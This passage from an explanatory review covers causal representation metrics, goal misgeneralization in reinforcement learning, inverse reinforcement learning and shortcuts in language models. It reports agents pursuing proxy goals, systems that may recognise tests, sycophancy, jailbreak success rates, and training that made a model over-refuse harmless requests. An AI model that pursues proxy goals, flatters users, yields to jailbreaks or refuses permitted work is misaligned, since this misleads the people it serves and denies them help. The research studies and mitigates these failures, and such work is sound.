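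The paper was corrected after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the inventors of the multiview method. The corrections clarify that different inputs do produce different pictures, as the theory requires, and fix a mistaken statement about the properties of $R^2$. The corrected paper still reports that no method consistently recovered the causes.

### Predicting causes without separating them

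$R^2$ measures how well all the learned variables together predict the true ones, while the MCC measures how strongly the learned and true variables correlate under the best one-to-one match, ignoring the signs of the correlations.

Suppose there are two true variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with variance 1. The table shows how four possible results of training would score, both when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and when their correlation is 0.8.

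| Learned variables | $R^2$, independent | MCC, independent | $R^2$, correlation 0.8 | MCC, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2z_2$ and $-z_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.63 |
| $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $0.5z_1 + z_2$ | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.98 |
| $z_1$ and unrelated noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The sum and difference in the second row determine $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. But neither learned variable corresponds to a single cause, and changing the first while holding the second fixed would change both causes. This mixing lowers the MCC, which can fall further with more variables. If each of four learned variables blends four independent causes in equal parts, the MCC can be as low as 0.5 while $R^2$ remains 1.

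Correlation between the causes can hide both kinds of failure. In the third row, which repeats the blends from the previous section, the correlation raises the MCC to almost 1. In the last row, the model has not recovered $z_2$ at all, but $z_1$ alone explains 64% of the variance of $z_2$, which raises the average $R^2$ to 0.82.

The gap between the two measures is large in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 simulated scenes, including people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots and traffic. The designers chose the causal variables and equations in each scene, so they know the right answer, and used rendering software to make the pictures and videos look realistic.

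They tested four recovery methods on three kinds of picture: a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. They also trained a network with the true variables as labels, for comparison. The averages were:

| Method | What it relies on | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the true variables | Labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | Differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
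| Contrastive learning | Comparisons between examples | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | Information shared between views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | Few links between the latent variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The contrastive method preserved nearly all the information about the causes but did not give each cause its own variable. This is not a failure of theory or of training, because the method aims only to recover variables as a block, like the multiview method in the table and unlike the contrastive method in the light tunnel. Chen and colleagues included this method's MCC for information. A reader who saw only the $R^2$ of 0.97 could still think the method had found the separate causes.

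A model can have a low MCC without blending causes. The usual version measures how close the relationship between each learned variable and its matching cause is to a straight line, so a learned variable equal to $z_1^3$ has a correlation of only 0.77 with a Gaussian $z_1$, even though it depends on nothing else. Many theorems allow this kind of distortion. A rank-based MCC would give this variable a perfect score.

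### When the assumptions don't hold

Chen and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the three scenes to suit the methods. The sufficient-change method requires $2n + 1$ environments if $n$ latent variables change between them, the same number as in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem when both the averages and the variances change. The scenes had only four, enough for one changing variable. The sparsity method assumes a causal graph with few links, and the scenes were not designed to ensure that.

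Because the designers control the simulator, they could generate a new version of the spring scene with 40,040 pictures and enough environments, and the MCC of the sufficient-change method clearly improved. In a separate test on pictures of people in rooms, they gave the same method the wrong environment labels. Its $R^2$ fell to $-6.8$, so its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average, while the network trained with the true variables kept an $R^2$ of 0.69. These results give the theory some support, since the method did better or worse as one would expect from the theorem. They also show that the method depends on correct environment labels.

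Scores on videos were lower. On a scene of falling objects and one of a robot at work, the MCC of five methods for sequences ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 and their $R^2$ from 0.49 to 0.65. Khemakhem and colleagues' version of the variational autoencoder, one of the five, had an MCC of 0.19 on both scenes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the falling objects were too small in the picture for the methods to track. Sensor noise may explain the contrastive method's result in the light tunnel, but it can't be the cause here because the simulated scenes have none.

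### Scores that mislead

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues searched the main machine learning conferences and one journal for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA published between 2020 and 2025. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used the MCC and nine used $R^2$. Some papers reported no standard measure of recovery.

Joshi and colleagues then built artificial representations whose quality they knew, so any wrong score had to come from the measure. Besides the effect of correlation, they found that the MCC can be high by chance. It uses the best match for each true variable, and with many learned variables and few examples, some match will look good. With half as many learned variables as examples, random numbers scored 0.83. They recommend using at least ten examples per learned variable and reporting a random representation's score next to the trained one's. This problem doesn't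 affect the light-tunnel scores, because the contrastive method learned five variables and the test set contained thousands of pictures.

The MCC can also be too low when a model spreads one cause over several variables. A network might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine it. Neither is perfectly correlated with the angle, so the MCC is below 1 even though the network has fully recovered the angle.

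Some evaluations use information that a real user wouldn't have. The original CITRIS experiments chose among trained models with a score that required the true causes. Gamella and colleagues left this step out as unrealistic, and saw no sign in their checks during training that omitting it had made the results worse. But they did follow the contrastive method's own procedure for drawing its causal graph, which keeps as many links as the true graph has and so, like the oracle in DomainBed, requires knowing part of the answer.

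### A test for separation

Yao and colleagues object that $R^2$ measures whether a variable is predictable, not whether a method has identified it, and they cite the light-tunnel study in warning about misinterpretation. Two of them, Dingling Yao and Locatello, also helped invent the multiview method that Gamella and colleagues tested. Yao and colleagues criticise the MCC too, but they overstate the problem by saying that it would be 1 for any linear blend of two causes. The blends in the table above score 0.63 and 0.98, and the score approaches 1 only for some blends, as the correlation between the causes becomes extreme.

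Their alternative, *T-MEX*, tests whether a learned variable is still related to a true variable once the other true variables are known. In the example where the two causes have a correlation of 0.8, a learned copy of $z_1$ is correlated with $z_2$, but among examples with the same $z_1$ the copy doesn't vary, so the relationship disappears. The blend $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ still rises with $z_2$ among those examples, so the test detects the mixing. T-MEX runs this test for every pair of a learned and a true variable and counts how often the result differs from what the method's theorem predicts, so a score near zero is good.

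Yao and colleagues tested T-MEX on a simulated problem in which estimating the effect of one observed variable on another requires adjusting for a hidden common cause, $z_1$. A well-trained model recovered $z_1$ with an $R^2$ of 0.998. When they corrupted its output by mixing in two other latent variables, T-MEX rose from 0.12 to 2.00, the number of variables mixed in, and the error in the estimated effect rose with it. The $R^2$ values might suggest instead that the corrupted output was the purer measurement of $z_1$, because its $R^2$ with $z_1$ was still 0.94, while its $R^2$ with the other two variables fell from 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.54 and 0.66.

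T-MEX has weaknesses too. It counts failed tests, so a representation that mixes the causes slightly can get the same score as one that mixes them heavily, and its results depend on the sample size and the statistical test. Joshi and colleagues list four properties that a good measure should have, such as giving random representations a score near zero, and they judge that T-MEX fully satisfies none of them. They recommend $R^2$ when the causes are correlated, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. The two positions are compatible if $R^2$ is used only to check whether a representation has kept the information about the causes, because a blend that loses none of it scores 1 however correlated the causes are. For the same reason, $R^2$ can't show whether the representation separates the causes.

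### Results on real data

Yao and colleagues point to applications of causal representation learning in climate science, ecology, psychology and biomedicine. Gamella and colleagues object to most demonstrations on real data because the true causes are unknown, so nobody can check whether the learned variables match them.

One real data set allows a partial check. It consists of videos of ants in groups of three, from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much they groom one another. Yao and colleagues computed T-MEX for 2,400 models that classify each frame as grooming or not, and kept those that were right more than 80% of the time. On average, models with a T-MEX of 0 estimated the effect of exposure more accurately than models with a T-MEX of 1. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise less than once in 200 times.

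This is evidence that T-MEX can pick out representations useful for a causal question, even among models that all classify well. But the models learned from frames that people had labelled, so they didn't have to discover the outcome as a hidden variable. In the light tunnel, where the methods had no such labels, the lamp's colours were the only causes that any of them recovered from real data.

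## Can varied environments settle which goal an agent learns?

A predictor that relies on a spurious feature gives wrong answers when the feature changes. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, can also fail through *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The experiments used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely.

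Their best-known experiment uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so memorising a few doesn't help. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. "Move right" was a *proxy goal*, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

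Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one.

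Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. Small displacements can be enough too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and then coped with coins anywhere. But small displacements aren't enough for every task. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner in training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

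### When several goals earn the same reward

If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape, although nothing in the training data favoured either.

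Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in 108 agents that they trained to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to seek a single object, and the other 96 learned to seek one object and then another. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

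The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues saw the reverse with the gem, so neither feature matters more in general.

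An agent's earlier training also mattered. Agents that had first learned to seek one object continued to value its features after a second stage that rewarded a different object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature less. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The levels and rewards of the last stage therefore don't determine the goal by themselves, even when the agent does well on them. But Brown and Young could predict much of the outcome from the sequence of training stages, using a model with only a few parameters.

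Different parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' agents have a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and an *actor*, which chooses the moves and learns from those estimates. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

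### Why a few separating levels barely count

Suppose an agent earns 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end, and never touches the coin on those levels, earns nothing on the levels that separate the two goals but still averages 0.99. The loss would be smaller in the real game, where an agent that bumps into the moved coin on 55% of those levels would lose less than half a percent.

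We can compare this agent with two others that seek the coin. One never fails, and the other fails 5% of the time on every level.

| Agent | Return on ordinary levels | Return on separating levels | Average return | Largest shortfall on any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Seeks the coin, perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seeks the coin, clumsily | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

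Maximising the average perfectly would produce a perfect coin-seeker. Real training stops at a merely good solution, and an agent with the wrong goal can have a higher average than a clumsy agent with the right one. Here, the clumsy agent does better only when levels that separate the two goals make up more than 5% of the total.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly on it and lose more than some amount $C$ of the true reward. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. The theorem assumes that pursuing the proxy perfectly on any other level also earns the maximum true reward, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. If training only guarantees a return within $\varepsilon$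 of the best possible, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy (a rule for choosing actions) meets the guarantee but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. The theorem establishes only that training may return such a policy.

### Training against the largest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest shortfall instead of maximising the average. Write $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$. Its *regret* on that level is the difference between the best possible return and its own:

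$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In *minimax regret* training, an adversary program searches for levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on the levels it finds. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the coin away from the end until the agent changes its behaviour. In the table above, even the clumsy coin-seeker scores better on this objective than the agent that runs to the end.

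The adversary has to maximise regret, because minimising the agent's return would lead it to levels that nobody can solve. An impossible level has zero regret, so maximising regret steers the adversary away from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. In most of their training runs, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes that their generator produced. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes.

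Their second theorem states that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in the original training set. The proof is short. The policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can play every level optimally, and the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of them. The theorem assumes that:

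- the adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment, and finds the worst one;
- the reward is correct on those levels;
- the agent sees everything relevant about the level it is playing;
- training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution.

An imperfect adversary weakens the bound in proportion to its error, and hidden information weakens it more. Suppose two levels look identical, with cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. The best it can do is guess, which gives it a regret of 0.5 on both levels. The objective then doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 on any other level, so the agent could pursue a proxy wherever its regret would stay below 0.5.

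Minimax regret resembles the worst-case training that failed in the example with two noise levels. That training could only reweight the two environments it was given, whereas the adversary in minimax regret can search for an environment where the proxy fails.

### What happened in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the proxy was "go to the dish". In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Collecting every key made sense in ordinary levels, which had 3 keys and 10 chests, but wasted time in distinguishing levels, which had 10 keys and 3 chests.

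They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two regret-based methods. PLR keeps a collection of the levels where the agent's estimated regret has been highest and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes altered copies of such levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

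Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. CoinRun needed 2% or less, so the required share varies by task. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some needed fewer distinguishing levels. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Ordinary training for 200 million steps uses about 1.6 million levels, so 0.001% is about 16 levels.

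Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on each level. A program can compute that return for a small maze, but it usually isn't available for harder tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its recent average. In the chest maze, this estimate misled the adversary, and ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training did. If the agent has never played a level well, its best return is close to its average, so the estimated regret is near zero and the level drops out of training.

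Every method also needed some distinguishing levels. When the share of these levels was low enough, most methods again produced agents that pursued the proxy, and when it was zero, the standard adversaries had nothing to select or copy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese, it could prevent the failure even though the original training set contained no distinguishing levels. Maps of the results in the corner maze also showed blind spots, positions where some agents failed to fetch the cheese but could fetch it elsewhere.

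Longer ordinary training helped only a little. In the dish maze at a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Changing how the agent perceived the maze also changed which goal it learned, even though the levels and rewards stayed the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded each position once, all the methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

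### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent and tries to work out what reward it is maximising. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues liken goal misgeneralization to this known difficulty. In their experiments, however, the reward was known, and the question was which goal the agent had learned from it.

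In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described exactly which rewards fit a given policy in one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. Let $R$ list the reward for each state the agent can be in, let $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ hold the same probabilities when the agent follows the policy $\pi$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal exactly when

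$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average. Many rewards satisfy it, always including $R = 0$, which makes all actions equally good.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. The first is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes what the agent does. The second arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can design the environments freely, a small number of well-chosen ones is enough to identify the reward up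 to scale and an added constant. The observer still can't rule out that the agent cares about nothing at all.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always, which gives an observer information about how strong their preferences are. If such an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, the rewards that fit are exactly

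$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are, $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v$ can be any function of the state. The observed behaviour determines the first term but leaves one free number, $v(s)$, for each state.

### Two flats

Take a tenant who lives in flat A or flat B and decides each month whether to stay or move. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, an observer sees the tenant choose either option half the time in both flats. Setting $v$ to zero in both flats gives an indifferent tenant, for whom every choice is worth the same. Setting it to 0 for A and 2 for B gives a tenant who prefers B but has to pay a deposit. After adding a constant, the rewards are:

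| Choice | Indifferent tenant | Tenant with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 2 |

The second tenant enjoys each month in B, but pays a deposit of 1 to move in and gets it back on leaving. Being in B is worth 2 more to this tenant than being in A. Next month's benefits count for half, so that advantage is worth 1 when the tenant chooses where to live next month, which exactly offsets the deposit. Under these conditions, we couldn't tell the two tenants apart however long we watched them.

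Changing the conditions can separate them:

| Conditions | Indifferent tenant in A tries to move | Tenant with a deposit in A tries to move |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 50% | 69% |
| Half of all moves fail, money changes hands at each attempt | 50% | 42% |
| Half of all moves fail, money changes hands only if the move succeeds | 50% | 50% |

A more patient tenant gives more weight to the months in B and moves there more often. Cao and colleagues prove that we can identify a reward up to a constant if we observe how an agent with that reward acts under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to new states.

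The last row is an exception because the reward there depends on where the tenant ends up as well as on the choice. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ng and others for this case. The best policy stays the same in every environment with discount factor $\gamma$ if the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ is increased by $\gamma\,\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$, where $\Upsilon$ is any function of the state. The deposit has this form, so no change to the chance of a successful move would reveal it.

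Later work made these conditions easier to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the rank of a matrix that holds exactly when observing several agents is enough to determine the reward. It also describes cases where the reward stays ambiguous but the data still suffice to train an agent that acts optimally in a new environment.

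The observer also needs to know the discount factors. In a small artificial problem with two observed agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried a grid of possible discount factors. For each combination, it found a reward that reproduced both agents' behaviour exactly. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a perfect fit to both agents did not guarantee the right reward.

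All these results assume that the agent maximises one fixed reward, at least approximately, but trained networks might not. Brown and Young's scores, which use a similar rule for random choices, predicted most but not all of their agents' preferences. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned incompatible proxies.

### Copying an expert

An agent can also learn by *imitation*, copying an expert's actions instead of seeking reward. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that such an agent can mistake an effect of the expert's actions for their cause. In their example, a light on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and so can drive worse than a network that has less information and must rely on the road.

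The mistake adds little to the training error. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames of video in every 200, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it is right 99% of the time. But when the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes. As with the coin, the examples that separate the two rules are only 1% of the data, but a network that gets them wrong fails at its task.

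De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by considering many possible sets of causes and using interventions to choose between them. They trained one network to imitate the expert while hiding random subsets of the input variables, so that it learned a separate policy for each subset. They then narrowed down the subsets either by letting the network act with different ones and keeping those that earned high reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. This led to better policies than ordinary imitation on simulated control tasks and video games in which the input also revealed the previous action.

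Both methods add information that the original recordings lack. When the network drives, its mistakes produce situations that the expert never got into, such as having a pedestrian ahead while the light is still off. For video games, de Haan and colleagues also had to extract the variables from images before they could hide any of them. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that there is no general guarantee that such variables are the right ones.

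### Goals that never come apart

Regret training, reward inference and de Haan and colleagues' interventions all depend on finding a situation in which the candidate goals or rules lead to different behaviour. If two policies act identically in every situation that training can produce, they have the same return and regret on every level, and an adversary cannot distinguish them. This is the agent equivalent of a spurious feature that never varies.

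The answer depends on the range of situations that training can produce, which can be wider than the original training set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary started with no levels that distinguished the goals, but it succeeded once it could move the cheese. If the simulator always drew the cheese in the same shade of yellow, however, no arrangement of walls and cheese would distinguish "get the cheese" from "get the yellow thing". A simulator will also always differ from the real world in some way, which matters if a system can recognise when it is being tested.

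Two goals that always lead to the same behaviour, such as maximising a reward measured in dollars or in cents, don't need to be told apart. The danger comes from goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour in deployment. An agent may still learn the intended goal, as many did in the dish maze when the dish was no easier to see than the cheese. But this is due to the design of the agent's inputs and network, because the rewards fitted both goals equally well.

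## What changes with language models trained on very broad data?

Language models learn from text written under far more conditions than any data set described so far. The main objection to invariance methods, which Lopez-Paz calls the "scaling hypothesis", is that a large enough corpus would show every correlation under every condition, so training would need no separate principle of invariance. A web-scale corpus describes cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons. It also contains statements about causes. Lopez-Paz quotes Judea Pearl's 2023 remark that he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because a program trained on text can cite the causal claims in it.

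The result of ordinary training, though, depends on how common each condition is. In Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 90% of the time in an ordinary environment and 10% in the reversed one. If a share $q$ of the pooled data comes from the reversed environment, colour agrees with the label at a rate of $0.9 - 0.8q$ overall. Ordinary training favours shape over colour only if this rate is below 0.75, so $q$ has to exceed about 19%. A corpus with 5% reversed examples contains both conditions, but colour is still right 86% of the time, and the model should rely on it. A smaller share can be enough when the intended feature has no noise, as with the coin in CoinRun.

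Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution. More text can also reinforce an error. If a corpus repeated often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, a model trained to predict text would learn to say so. Breadth also can't help with a relationship that is the same throughout the corpus. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already conceded that ordinary training would probably work if the training environments covered every condition. The disagreement is therefore about how fully the training data covers those conditions, which may vary by feature.

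### Do shortcuts persist in current models?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on *natural language inference*. Each question gives two pieces of text and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers deleted all the nouns, which makes many questions difficult or impossible for people, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

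$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

They compared two benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI. In MNLI, the second sentence often contains a cue to the answer, such as a negation when it contradicts the first. The annotators who wrote ANLI were trying to fool strong models, which left less room for such cues. The seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. For OLMo 3 32B, accuracy on MNLI fell from 89% to about 73%, where guessing would score 33%. A 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, trained on the same data, kept almost as much of its advantage on MNLI as the larger one (68% compared with 70%).

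The models might instead have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. But when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public OLMo training corpus, they found the source text of 72% of the questions in ANLI's first round and only 21% of those in MNLI. They also wrote 368 new questions, based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, that no model could have been trained on. With the nouns removed from the questions, all eight models kept more of their performance on the new questions written in MNLI's style than on those written without its cues. Removing the function words that carry the cues reversed this advantage.

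These results show that the models can exploit the cues, but not that the cues override the meaning of an intact sentence. When all the nouns are removed, a model may have little else to go on. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was a partial exception. It kept 43% of its advantage on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 questions from each task.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that OLMo-2, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o use another kind of shortcut, associating a question's grammatical pattern with its subject area. The test replaces words in a question with antonyms or makes the question disfluent. If the model still gives the original answer, it is probably responding to the pattern rather than the meaning.

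### Letting the model adapt to its context

IRM discards features whose relationship with the label varies. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, propose keeping them and letting the model infer from context how to use them. A language model already does something similar when it explains gravity differently to a teenager and to a physics graduate. Their method, *in-context risk minimization* (ICRM), has three steps:

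1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of examples from it.
2. Train a transformer to predict each label from its own input and the earlier inputs in the sequence, without showing it the earlier labels.
3. In a new environment, present the inputs one at a time, so that each prediction can draw on the inputs before it.

Gupta and colleagues prove that, without context, the ideal ICRM predictor matches the one from ordinary training. If the inputs reveal enough about their environment, the ICRM predictor approaches the best rule for that environment as the context grows.

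In Colored MNIST, unlabelled pictures reveal the environment. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 70% of pictures when colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in 30% when it agrees 10% of the time. After a few dozen pictures, a model trained on both environments could tell which one it was in and interpret the colours accordingly. It would then be right at least 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best invariant rule. But if it were trained only at 80% and 90% agreement, it would never need to reverse its use of colour, and the objective would not determine whether it did so. Gupta and colleagues' theorem for new environments has a similar limit. It assumes Gaussian latent variables and covers only environments that are closer to a training environment than to a copy of one with the two labels swapped.

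They tested ICRM on four sets of images. The table gives average accuracy in new environments:

| Data set | What differs between environments | Ordinary training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Type of image corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

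On FEMNIST, the gain comes from adapting to the writer, but on Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C the model shows almost all of the gain before it has seen any context. Gupta and colleagues also trained on sequences that mixed the environments. This cut the FEMNIST score to 80.9% but made almost no difference on the other two data sets, so the gains there can't come from sorting the examples by environment. They think training on sequences taught the network better features.

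These were image classifiers, so the results don't show how well a large language model adapts. Gupta and colleagues also warn that, by adapting to its context, a model might learn to use harmful spurious correlations that predict well in some environments.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Sometimes a developer wants the context to make no difference. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, studied two such cases. In *sycophancy*, a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion. In a *jailbreak*, extra text gets a model to fulfil a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Their main method does not need anyone to write the right answers:

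1. Record the model's own response to a clean prompt.
2. Add the irrelevant cue to the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the prompt with the cue.

A variant trains the network's internal activations instead. On the part of the prompt after the cue, it pulls them towards the activations that the clean prompt produced. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Measure | Before | Training on responses | Training on activations |
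|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids agreeing with a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on responses stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not test it. The tests mixed familiar and new kinds of jailbreak, so the 2.9% does not measure performance on new kinds alone. The effect on sycophancy was larger for some other models. Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy 68% of the time before training and about 80% after training with either method.

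Gemma 3 4B learned to respond more consistently to two versions of a prompt without processing them more similarly. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on responses to reduce sycophancy, its activations on the two versions moved further apart.

IRM has to infer which features to ignore from several environments, whereas here the developer specifies them by choosing the cues. The model must also already behave well on the clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had originally answered safely, because the same training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

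### Reward models and counterfactual pairs

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If it gives the two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

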